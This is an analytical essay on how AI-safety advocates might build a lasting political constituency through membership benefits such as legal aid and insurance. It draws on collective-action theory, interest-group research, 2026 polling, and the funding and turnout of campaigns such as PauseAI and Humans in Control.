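# Building a durable public constituency for AI safety through membership benefits

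## What a membership constituency is, and why AI safety lacks one

A constituency, in the sense that matters to lobbyists, is a group that politicians can identify and expect to reward or punish them over an issue. American farmers and American retirees are examples. Both owe part of their political influence to large membership bodies, which many people joined for reasons that had little to do with politics, such as an insurance policy or a discount. Such bodies are benefit organizations, which people join largely for goods or services that only members receive, and which also do politics. A cause-driven campaign is a group that people join or fund mainly because they share its political aim. People who want governments to control the risks of artificial intelligence have so far relied mostly on experts, think tanks and cause-driven campaigns.

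Suppose two organizations want a law requiring AI companies to let outside inspectors examine their most powerful systems before release. One charges $50 a year and gives its members legal aid in workplace disputes and a small insurance policy. The other charges the same but offers only the cause. Each signs up 100,000 people in the months after a frightening accident with an AI system. Ten years later, one may have more members and the other more influence. People who joined for the legal aid might stay for the whole decade without ever writing to a senator, while people who joined for the cause might write every week for a year and then leave.

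### Public goods and free riders

The inspection law is what economists call a public good. If it makes AI systems safer, it makes them safer for everyone, and nobody can withhold that safety from free riders, who benefit from a group's lobbying without helping to pay for it.

Suppose the law is worth $500 to each of 10 million people, dues are $50, and each new member raises the chance of passage by one in ten million. A new member's expected gain from joining is $500 divided by 10 million, or five thousandths of a cent, far less than the $50 in dues. If she considers only her own interest, she won't join. If everyone reasons this way, nobody lobbies, and 10 million people go without a law that each would gladly have paid for.

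Many people do join campaigns. Someone who counts the gain to all 10 million people gets an expected return of $500 for her $50, so she should join. This suggests that a cause-driven campaign draws on people who care a good deal about strangers, or who simply like doing their part. There are probably far fewer of them than there are people who tell a pollster they favor the law.

A selective benefit is something of value that only members receive. If membership includes legal aid that our reluctant member values at $60, the dues are worth paying for the aid alone, whatever she thinks of the law's chances. They are still worth paying next year, when AI may have dropped out of the news. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of lobbying on this point. The weakness of using selective benefits to build a constituency for AI safety is that she may not care about the AI law at all.

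*Incentive Systems*, a 1961 paper by the political scientists Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson, divides the incentives for joining an organization into material, social ("solidary" in the paper) and purposive. Material incentives have a money value, like wages or insurance. Social incentives, such as friendship, status and the fun of meetings, depend little on what the organization is for. Purposive incentives are the satisfaction of working toward the organization's stated goal. Most organizations offer a mixture, and the mixture affects how durable their membership is, because people who join for different reasons also leave for different reasons. A member who joined for insurance leaves when someone else sells it for less. One who joined for friendship leaves when her friends do. A purposive member is liable to leave when the goal seems achieved, hopeless or less urgent than something else.

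### What "AI safety" covers

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing advanced systems from escaping human control and possibly killing everyone. A recruiter needs the broader sense, which also covers job loss, scams, surveillance and harm to children.

The range of dangers matters because selective benefits can address only some of them. An organization cannot protect its members from human extinction without protecting everyone else too, so those who care most about loss of control cannot offer that protection as a membership benefit. Job loss and fraud affect individual households, which an organization can help directly. A laid-off bookkeeper can use retraining or a lawyer, and a man who sent his savings to a caller with a cloned voice could have used insurance. Such benefits could attract members, who could then add their numbers to efforts to prevent loss of control, if they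 agreed to.

Many people's worries about AI also start with the everyday harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose first concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), from Gallup, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. By contrast, existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy.

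That last place is limited evidence of low concern, since something has to come last in any ranking. In the September 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. But "human control" is a milder phrase than "existential risk", and a recruiter who opened with extinction would still be starting with the hardest case to make.

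Some people in the field do not want to recruit broadly. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will eventually drop existential risk, and that demands that mobilize people, such as a moratorium on data centers, are not necessarily good policy. He would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whichever organized constituencies take part will shape the result. Both could be right. If anything, Leicht's objection applies more strongly to a benefit organization than to a protest movement, because people who joined for legal aid never signed up to an AI goal.

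### Wide concern, low priority

By late 2026, a clear majority of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling center of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a similar result in February, with 63% saying too quickly, 2% too slowly and 16% unsure.

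Salience, as distinct from support, is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, and AI's salience was low. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Twenty-nine percent named the economy in some form, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. AI does not appear on the published list, which includes answers given by as few as 4% of voters. The top issues changed little in the autumn. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) again put the economy first, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) had the economy, healthcare and the Iran war in the lead.

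Congressional staff had a similar view of voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staffers, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living as one of the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterms, while 6% picked AI and data centers. The 6% may be the most important figure for finding a constituency, because a constituency depends on what politicians expect, and few of the people who advise them expected voters to punish anyone over AI.

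In the November exit polls, AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Big majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Part of the gap between this and Pew's result probably comes from the questions, since many more people will agree that a named issue mattered to them than will think of it unprompted. But part of the gap looks real, because a data center is built in a particular place and its neighbors can go to a hearing about it. It is doubtful that this opposition would carry over to support for a law on inspecting AI systems, since a person can oppose the building because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on the AI systems inside it.

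Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, draws the same distinction in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He expects further accidents to raise its priority suddenly. That is quite possible, and a cause-driven campaign would benefit at once, but it would be harder to sustain the campaign when public concern fades again.

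Climate change has recently lost prominence in this way. *The Earth is sizzling, but climate isn't a hot topic for Democrats* (Riccardi, McDermott and Willingham, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates raised the subject constantly in the 2020 primaries but hardly mentioned it in their 2026 campaigns, in a year that scientists thought might be the hottest on record. The Sunrise Movement, which had organized young people around global warming, changed its mission to a broader fight against President Trump. In *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*, Deiseroth (2026) accepts that a majority of voters still express concern about climate change and says that generic climate messages always test well, but argues that this brings little political benefit because few voters rank the issue high. She writes for the Searchlight Institute, a think tank that has urged Democrats to stop mentioning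 climate change, and is disputing a university report that found a modest benefit in raising it. An organization that relies on purposive members alone is vulnerable to this kind of decline, however sound its cause.

### Why no constituency has formed

AI safety lacks a membership constituency partly because the field did not try to build one. For years its members took what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game" approach, taking jobs in AI companies and governments and arguing for caution from there. Many feared that public attention to very powerful AI would set off a race to build it. Transformer points out that this fear had some basis, since a 2014 bestseller warning about superintelligence helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. The inside game had successes, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but it did not build a body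 of voters. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

The people with grievances about AI are also scattered. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI clauses in their contracts, towns have fought data centers, and researchers have written about the loss of human control. Transformer found little cohesion among them. A senator's office can identify the writers' union and perhaps the neighbors of a building site, but it can't identify "the 64% who think AI is moving too fast" because they have no membership list and hold no meetings.

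Neither party has won them over. In July, 51% of adults told Daniller and colleagues that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest such share for any of the twelve policy areas in the survey. Labow reports that in September, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Politicians have little to fear yet from voters who don't associate the issue with a party. But an organization that started now could recruit Republicans and Democrats together, which climate groups can no longer easily do.

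The AI industry is already organized. Leading the Future, a network of political committees with money from venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. It doesn't need members to raise this money. Its opponents are unlikely to match the sum, but they could offer politicians votes instead, if someone can show that the votes exist.

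### How to tell whether pressure lasts

A ten-year horizon makes less sense if the decisive choices about AI fall in the next two or three years. A slow-growing membership would then arrive late, and the money spent building it would have done more good in a quick campaign. Transformer raises the same difficulty about the British campaign against the slave trade, which took two decades from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the act of 1807. Durability would still have some value on short timelines, because laws need defenders after they pass and companies will keep lobbying for as long as there is money in AI.

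The durability of pressure can be measured fairly exactly by the renewal rate, the share of members who are still members a year later. Small differences in this rate compound. Suppose 100,000 people joined each of the two imaginary organizations. After ten years, about 35,000 of them would remain in an organization where 90% renew every year, and about 2,800 in one where 70% do.

Membership alone is a poor guide to political pressure, however, so it has to be considered alongside the active share, meaning the percentage of members who do something political in a year, such as contacting a representative. If 2% of the 35,000 members and 25% of the 2,800 are active, each organization has 700 active members. On these invented figures, the smaller organization has as many active members with about a twelfth of the membership, and the case for benefits would have to rest on something else, such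 as income or the size of the membership list a lobbyist can cite.

Independent income is money that no single donor or business partner can withdraw or attach conditions to. Dues from many members qualify, but a grant from one foundation does not. A large fee from one insurance company doesn't really qualify either, even though the company pays it only because of the members. A benefit organization's independent income should be measured after it has paid for the benefits. If 35,000 people each pay $50 a year, the organization collects $1.75 million, but it must first pay the lawyers and the insurer from that.

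The final measure is policy won and defended, meaning laws or rules that the organization helped bring about and that have survived an attempt to remove them. It is the hardest of the four to apply, because a law can survive for reasons unrelated to the group that claims it. But it catches failures that the others miss, such as the loss of Biden's October 2023 executive order, which was a success for insider advocacy until President Trump rescinded it.

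## Why people join for benefits, and where the money for politics comes from

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organize to pursue it, at least in large groups. Many political scientists in the 1950s had assumed that they would. According to Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, David Truman argued in 1951 that groups form more or less spontaneously when economic or political changes disturb people's lives. If Truman was right, a bad enough AI accident would produce a lasting AI safety lobby that wouldn't need to sell insurance to fund itself.

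### Olson's argument

Olson agreed with his opponents that people mostly follow their own interests where money is at stake, but argued that their conclusion did not follow. Self-interested people in a large group will free-ride even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it.

Yet some large groups do have lobbies. Olson concluded that they must either force people to pay or sell them something that only members can have. The lobby is then a by-product of the organization's other work, so his account is called by-product theory. He applied it to American unions, farm organizations and professional associations.

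Small groups can pay for lobbying without offering membership benefits. If one of four manufacturers stands to gain millions from a tariff, it may pay for the lobbying by itself and let the other three ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Walker reports that in the 1940s about 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half its funds, and that in 1981 dues at the US Chamber of Commerce ran from $100 to more than $75,000. The leading AI companies are few and have a great deal at stake, so they can pay for lobbying without benefits such as insurance to attract members. Tens of millions of people worry about AI, but each has little to gain from paying.

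Olson also made an exception for charities and religious bodies. He thought his logic could be stretched to cover them but was not particularly useful for studying them. Some supporters of AI safety give for reasons closer to a charitable donor's than a dairy farmer's. Olson never meant his by-product theory to explain supporters like these, but it is a better guide to the others.

### The condition for joining

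Olson's argument, with room added for other motives, amounts to a condition that a person's reasons for joining must meet:

private benefit + (change in the chance of winning × value of winning) + social and moral reward > dues

For the AI inspection law, the political return (the part in parentheses) is one in ten million times $500, or $0.00005. If dues are $60, someone who gets no social or moral reward from belonging will therefore join only if the private benefit is worth almost the full $60 to her. Even if the law were worth $50,000 to her, because it might save her job, the political return would be only half a cent.

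She may overestimate her influence, a possibility that Moe allows for in *The Organization of Interests* (1980) by considering members with imperfect information. But to join for the politics alone, she would have to believe that her $60 raised the chance of passage by 12 percentage points, which would be a large error. Misjudgment is more likely to matter when other benefits nearly cover the dues. If she values the legal aid at $55, she only needs to believe that she raises the chance by a little over one point.

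If the social and moral reward term can be any size, the condition explains nothing, because it is compatible with anybody joining anything. Olson thought that altruism on the necessary scale was logically possible but usually of no practical importance. That is a claim about how many people get a large moral reward from joining, and we can only test it by looking at real groups.

A campaign might also hope to do without benefits by coordinating its supporters better. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models how far this could go. In the model, a group wins something of equal value to every member if enough of them act, and each member knows how burdensome acting would be for them but not for the others. An organizer who can neither pay nor punish anyone asks for volunteers. If too few volunteer, the organizer calls off the effort, so nobody acts in vain. If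 more than enough volunteer, the organizer picks exactly the number required at random. Each person picked then knows that the effort will fail without them, so their chance of making the difference rises from one in ten million to certainty.

People may still be tempted to say no at the start and hope that enough others say yes. As the group grows, this ruins the effort unless the number of people required rises more slowly than the group's size to the power of two-thirds. If the group becomes a thousand times larger, for example, the number required must rise less than a hundredfold. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that such an organization can be effective for groups of thousands, but that at the scale of a nation it may do no better than no organization at all, unless it has powers of coercion. Nobody in the model enjoys taking part, so the result applies only to self-interested people.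 For AI safety, it suggests that good organizing could fill a hearing room, but probably couldn't get ten million people to pay dues.

### A rival that does no lobbying

Suppose the benefit costs $40 a year to provide and members pay $60 for it. That leaves $20 per member for politics, or $2 million a year from 100,000 members.

Now suppose a firm that does no lobbying offers the same benefit for $45, making $5 on each customer. A member who switches saves $15 and gives up a political return of $0.00005, so she'll switch unless belonging is worth at least $15 to her for some other reason. The organization could match the $45, but its political budget would fall to $500,000, and another firm could then charge $42. Competition eventually pushes the price down to about $40, which leaves nothing for politics.

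In *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, an early review of Olson's book, Wagner (1966) accepted that large groups tend not to form unless they provide members with some divisible service. But he argued that Olson had not adequately considered the institutions through which people deal with one another. The market in which the service is sold is one such institution, and it may be the most important one for a benefit organization.

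Olson conceded in a footnote that an organization in a perfectly competitive market, with no special advantage, would have no spare money for a lobby. He replied that most markets are not like that, and that an organization's political and economic work can help each other, as when its lobbyists win it a tax break. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory. To pay for politics, an organization now needs a benefit that others can't sell as cheaply or as well, rather than just a useful one.

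### What can protect the surplus

The strongest protection against cheaper rivals is a law that requires people to join. Many American states require every practicing lawyer to belong to the state bar association, so no rival can take its members by charging less. Unions gained something similar where employers agreed to employ only union members. Olson observed that democracies often tolerate compulsory membership in a body that bargains with employers, but hesitate to make anyone join a political one. An AI safety organization can't expect a legislature to make people join it.

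Another protection is a benefit that only the organization can produce. Olson's best example is the American Medical Association, whose local societies helped defend their members against malpractice suits. The defense consisted largely of other members' willingness to testify, which an insurance company could not sell. The same doctors were available to testify against non-members, who therefore paid more for insurance or had trouble getting it at all. This threat helps explain why the benefit worked so well. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership in the medical society, and with it his insurance.

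The association's journal was a more innocent reason to join. In a survey of Michigan doctors, 89% received it, and fewer than 30% read any medical literature other than it and a state society's journal. The journal was also the association's main source of profit, because drug companies paid to advertise in it. Olson contrasted the doctors with college professors, who get their journals and conferences from learned societies separate from their political association. He thought professors might be as powerful as doctors if one organization both provided the journals and conferences and represented them politically.

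Group purchasing offers weaker protection from competitors. An organization with 100,000 members may get an insurance policy for $40 per member that would cost each of them $60 individually, and it can keep part of the difference. But a large employer or an alumni association can bargain with the same insurer, and the organization's advantage shrinks once one does.

Trust may be more useful, particularly for services that people can't judge until they need them. Someone buying legal aid doesn't know whether the lawyer will return her calls, so she might reasonably pay $60 to an organization she believes is on her side rather than $45 to a company she has never heard of. Olson noted that a good reputation earned in politics can help an organization's business, and AARP now earns large royalties by licensing its name to companies that sell to its members. But the name loses its value if the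 products are poor.

Tax status also helps. An exempt organization keeps the $4.20 that a 21% tax on profits would take from a $20 surplus, provided its exemption covers that income. But this advantage can become a political liability. *Amber Waves of Gain*, a hostile report by the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, accuses the Farm Bureau of using its nonprofit status to build a political war chest although most of its members are customers of its businesses, not farmers.

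These protections don't have to cover the whole $20, because some members will pay a little extra for the politics. Wikisum's *Hansen*, a set of unsigned student notes on a 1985 article by the political scientist John Mark Hansen, describes a buyer who could get insurance from an ordinary insurer but chooses the Farm Bureau because of its politics. That seems plausible when the prices are close, but less so when the buyer has to pay a third more.

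A well-protected surplus also gives leaders more freedom to choose the organization's policy. Olson pointed out that members who need the benefit have a reason to stay even when they disagree with that policy, and that this may be why many lobbies take positions their own members must dislike. In principle, people who joined for legal aid could pay for lobbying on loss of control over AI without caring about the issue, but they could equally well pay for lobbying for the opposite position if the leaders changed their minds.

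### The organizer as entrepreneur

Somebody has to create a benefit before anyone can join for it. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Robert Salisbury compared a group's organizer to the founder of a business. The organizer puts up the capital to create benefits and offers them to members at a price, and the group survives as long as both the organizer and the members gain. *Collective Action and Interest Group Formation*, a textbook chapter, uses AARP as an example of how members gain, since its hotel and insurance discounts can save them more than they pay in dues.

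The organizer might gain a salary, a position or some influence over policy, and how they spend the surplus depends on which they want. An organizer who wants influence will spend it on lobbying, but one who mainly wants to run a successful organization may prefer to spend it on lower dues or a bigger office, and members who joined for the benefits won't object.

Salisbury's comparison also shows why timing is a problem. If it costs $1 million to hire the lawyers, negotiate the insurance and find the first members, an organization with an annual surplus of $20 per member needs 50,000 members for a full year to recover that money. Until then, it has no money of its own to spend on politics and relies on loans or donations.

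Researchers have written less about organizers than about members. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) argues that most of the literature on group formation virtually ignores them. A related paper, *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), reports a survey of 60 founders of national public interest groups. The paper attributes the growth in the number of such groups to low start-up costs, the spread of affluence and education, rapid social change, and more activity by patrons (large outside funders).

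### What a survey of groups found

Walker gives the most complete account of where groups got their money. In 1980 and 1981 he surveyed 913 national membership associations concerned with public policy, excluding unions and business corporations, and 564 returned usable answers. Of these, 117 were what he called citizen groups, which anyone could join whatever their occupation. An AI safety organization open to the public would be a citizen group.

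Few of the citizen groups resembled Olson's model. Only about 15% offered insurance, and over a third of those considered it an unimportant benefit. Even fewer offered discounts on consumer goods. On average, insurance commissions and direct services to individuals brought in about 1% of their revenue.

They relied on patrons instead. Eighty-nine percent of citizen groups had received outside money to get started, compared with 34% of the trade and professional groups whose members worked in the private sector. The difference was still there in their 1980 budgets:

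| Average share of revenue, 1980 (Walker) | Citizen groups | Private-sector occupational groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | 36.3% | 76.8% |
| Publications and conferences | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Gifts from individuals | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Foundations | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| Government | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Other associations | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Investments, commissions, sales and fees | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| Loans and other | 2.1% | 1.1% |

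Walker concluded that organizers had got around Olson's problem mainly by finding money outside their membership. This would explain why so many citizen groups appeared in the 1960s and 1970s, although by-product theory gave little reason to expect them. Half of the citizen groups in the survey had been founded since 1960.

Groups that started with money from a foundation or a wealthy individual tended to keep receiving it from the same kind of source. Walker uses Students for a Democratic Society, the American student movement, to show what can happen when that money stops. The group grew from about 150 activists in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers. As the students became more radical, the union ended the grants. Dues were not enough to keep the movement going, and its staff and central organization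 collapsed almost immediately.

The survey is weaker evidence against selective benefits than it first appears, because it counts groups rather than members. AARP and its affiliate, the National Retired Teachers Association, together counted as one citizen group out of 117, yet they had grown from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. Walker himself attributed this growth to insurance, travel and discounts. For building a constituency that politicians can see, that one case probably deserves more weight than a hundred small groups that depend on grants. The survey also leaves out unions, the largest organizations Olson had in mind.

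The survey could reach only groups that still existed, so it provides little evidence of how many patron-funded groups, or groups that tried to sell benefits, had failed. It is also old, and Marchetti (2021), in *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, suggests that Walker's findings on patrons need another look now that groups can mobilize people online. Cheaper recruitment would reduce the need for start-up money, but it would do so for every competing cause too. Andrews and Edwards, reviewing research on advocacy organizations, criticize the field for relying too much on large national groups and for concentrating on recruitment and selective incentives while doing little research on whether the groups have any influence.

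### Political motives among members

Surveys of members support Olson's theory less than the growth of AARP does. *Incentives in Collective Action Organizations*, by the sociologist David Knoke, compares what members wanted from their organizations with what they contributed. Members with a stronger interest in the organization's values or social life were more likely to give time and money. Material benefits either had no relation to involvement or attracted people who were unwilling to participate. These findings are compatible with by-product theory, in which members only have to pay their dues. But they suggest that an organization will have trouble getting more than dues from people who join for the benefits.

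Benefits also seem to affect who joins. Claassen (2013) compared group members with other people who cared about the same issue. Members' opinions differed most from those of the other people in groups that mainly offered a chance to express a view, and less in groups that offered material or social benefits. This smaller difference would make it harder for a senator to dismiss a benefit organization's members as zealots.

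The best evidence that politics can itself attract members comes from Hansen (1985), *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, which tracks the total membership of the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders over time. Hansen expected people to respond to political benefits mainly in threatening times, and the membership figures fit that prediction. According to Wikisum, the reasoning is that people will risk a small loss, such as dues that may achieve nothing, to avoid a larger one. For example, a farmer might join to keep a subsidy but not to win one. Totals for three organizations can't show why any particular person joined, but the pattern is hard to explain if politics makes no difference.

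For AI safety, this suggests recruiting around things people already have and could lose, such as a job or their savings. Recruiting around an inspection law that doesn't exist yet is harder, because the law would be a gain. Once the law is in force, an attempt to repeal it might bring in more members than the campaign to pass it did.

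## How long cause-driven campaigns last

In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign group PauseAI UK within days, after rogue AI agents hacked several companies and amid prominent warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, as Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). Only two people had come to the group's first protest, in 2023. The new recruits didn't need a benefit such as insurance to persuade them to join, so a cause can clearly attract people after a fright, but it is less clear that it can keep them.

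### The campaigns in late 2026

PauseAI UK belongs to PauseAI, a federation of national groups that wants a treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma started the federation in 2023 on Discord, an online chat service. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters, and had run on less than $600,000 in total, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The post is a fundraising appeal co-written by PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, and its figures exclude PauseAI US, a separate organization.

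PauseAI holds marches, briefs politicians and asks supporters to write to their representatives. It recently gave its chapters a tool that lets supporters send a personalized email in under a minute, and the French chapter estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails in a campaign about jobs. PauseAI could not track participation at all before it had this tool, so nobody can calculate what share of its supporters were active in earlier years. The email count still doesn't show how many people took part, because a few hundred supporters could have sent several emails each.

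PauseAI's volunteers get training, advice and company. About 80 people from 15 countries attended a training conference in Brussels in 2026. PauseAI also lists guides to flyering, lobbying and protesting, and more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects. Nearly all of these benefits help people to campaign. A volunteer who loses interest in AI has no use for a guide to lobbying about it, but she might still want a benefit such as legal aid.

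Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, offers its volunteers something similar. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. The group wants to make AI safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and is organizing in states likely to vote early in the primaries. In August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. When it announced the change, the group said that people have proved willing to take part, but that it is too early to know whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and keep their teams going without close help from staff.

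ControlAI works mainly to persuade politicians. Da Rui and Fournes group it with policy organizations that brief lawmakers and draft proposals, and see PauseAI's job as supplying the voters who would make those briefings matter. They say Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. One conversation doesn't show that public support would have changed her vote, but hers is the kind of request a politician makes when she can't see a constituency for an issue.

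Grace (2026), in *Memo*, describes the newest and least demanding proposal, a membership group called Firebell. People would join by signing a declaration that AI is an emergency and a grave danger to the human race. Members would get a private forum and a collection of ideas for "making noise", from raising the subject at Thanksgiving to ringing bells across a city at 8pm. There might also be leaderboards for recruiting. In Clark and Wilson's terms, these are social and purposive incentives. The ease of joining should help Firebell grow, but it would also make the membership figure hard for a politician to interpret, because endorsing a statement is weak evidence of how someone will vote.

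### What remains after a surge

PauseAI's London rally on November 21, two months after the surge in sign-ups, drew around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gives a similar figure and says that most of the marchers were young. PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. Its previous record was about 300 people, in London in February.

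If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 new sign-ups, the rally drew at most one person for every 20 new sign-ups, and some of the marchers had surely joined earlier. The number of sign-ups therefore greatly overstates how many people the campaign can get onto a street, though the turnout isn't bad given that many supporters live far from London and could have sent an email instead. Two months is also too short to show how many supporters will remain after a year or two.

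Alarming news doesn't draw a crowd everywhere. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in the same week as PauseAI UK's September protest in Downing Street, as Torrez reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). The comparison is rough because the San Francisco rally was on a weekday morning, a poor time for a protest. Still, a rally under the same name had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in March, and the September rally was no bigger after six months of worsening news about AI.

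Da Rui and Fournes expect attention to come in bursts. They borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler for a brief period when far more people than usual want to take part, and argue that only a movement that already exists can make use of it. This seems right, and PauseAI UK's experience in September supports it. But their argument doesn't explain how a movement can pay its staff and keep its organizers in the years between bursts. Selective benefits are one way to do this.

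### Why supporters drift away

Campaigns also fade because supporters find it hard to tell whether they are winning. For example, PauseAI UK organized an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 policymakers signed. News coverage of the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have caused this, or Google may have planned it anyway. A volunteer who collected signatures will probably never find out, and she is even less likely to see the treaty she joined to support.

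Partial wins create another problem, because supporters want different things. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. If a government passed a law on child safety or job loss, some of these people would reasonably feel that they had got what they wanted. A cause-driven campaign therefore partly shares the weakness of a benefit organization, whose members may not care about its main political aim.

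Volunteers also tire, move house or have children. Da Rui and Fournes admit that losing one or two main volunteers could end a young chapter, and sometimes did. Suppose a chapter has two organizers, each with a 30% chance of leaving in any year. The chapter has a 49% chance of lasting the year if it needs both of them, and a 91% chance if either could run it alone. The gain would be smaller in practice, since friends who run a group together may well leave together, but it explains why PauseAI's German chapter tries to make sure that each local group can survive losing its leader. Paid staff would provide the same protection but cost more.

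Friendship can keep people in a campaign when conviction doesn't. Da Rui and Fournes cite a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but some withdrew before it began. Ties to other participants and earlier organizing experience were better predictors of who went than strength of conviction was. McAdam studied who turned up for one summer rather than who renews a membership for ten years, but his finding suggests that a campaign with good local groups may last longer than its lack of insurance and discounts would imply.

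### A few donors decide

The most immediate threat to these campaigns in 2026 was running out of money. When da Rui and Fournes made their appeal, PauseAI had enough to last about four months, until October. They said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The larger sum would pay for a fundraising director, among other staff, so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing".

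PauseAI continued after October. Its French chapter called a march for November 14 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, as Boero reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (2026), and the London rally followed a week later. However, marches by national chapters are weak evidence about the central body's finances, because PauseAI is turning its chapters into separate legal entities that raise their own money. The British chapter, PauseAI UK, had already faced a funding cutoff. It cost about £100,000 a year, and the central body, which had paid all of it, could continue only until the end of June. The chapter had secured no funding beyond that, yet it was still organizing protests in September.

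Dues could in principle replace the grants. At $50 a year, PauseAI would need 6,000 paying members to raise the $300,000, before collection costs. The French chapter, the first to support itself, has a little over 100. It pays staff and has opened ten local groups since December 2025, so a small dues-paying group can do useful work. Replacing the grants would take far more paying members, though, and most of the September recruits have so far contributed little to PauseAI UK beyond signing up.

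Vael Gates, a founder of Humans in Control who no longer runs it, thinks grassroots groups have had far less money than other parts of the AI safety field. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that a shortage of funds can also make organizations too timid to act when they could have achieved a great deal. As a founder, Gates is not a neutral judge of how much money these groups deserve, but the point about timidity is plausible, since an organization that may close within months has good reason not to hire.

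Even generous donors might all run short of money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Many of the field's funders, including employees of those companies and the OpenAI Foundation, hold much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted put the chance of such a crash at 10% or somewhat more. Another suggested that donations would matter less in that world, presumably because dangerous AI would be further off. But a campaign that closed during the slump would have to start again when progress resumed.

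A campaign can depend on donors without depending on AI executives. Humans in Control refuses money from the founders and top executives of the leading AI companies, though it accepts donations from those companies' employees, and it is asking for small recurring gifts to broaden its base. This should make it more independent, but it also means turning down some of the richest people who worry about AI. The collapse of Students for a Democratic Society shows the danger of relying on a single patron.

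### Political money without members

An organization can also pressure politicians without any members. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, so long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that committees favoring tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms, while committees on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million is more than 70 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

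These committees have different goals. The Public First network wants binding rules for the most advanced AI because it thinks such systems could be catastrophic. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Gage calls two other committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, populist because they object mainly to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Some of the money for "members-free" pressure therefore comes from membership bodies that people joined for other reasons, much as by-product theory predicts.

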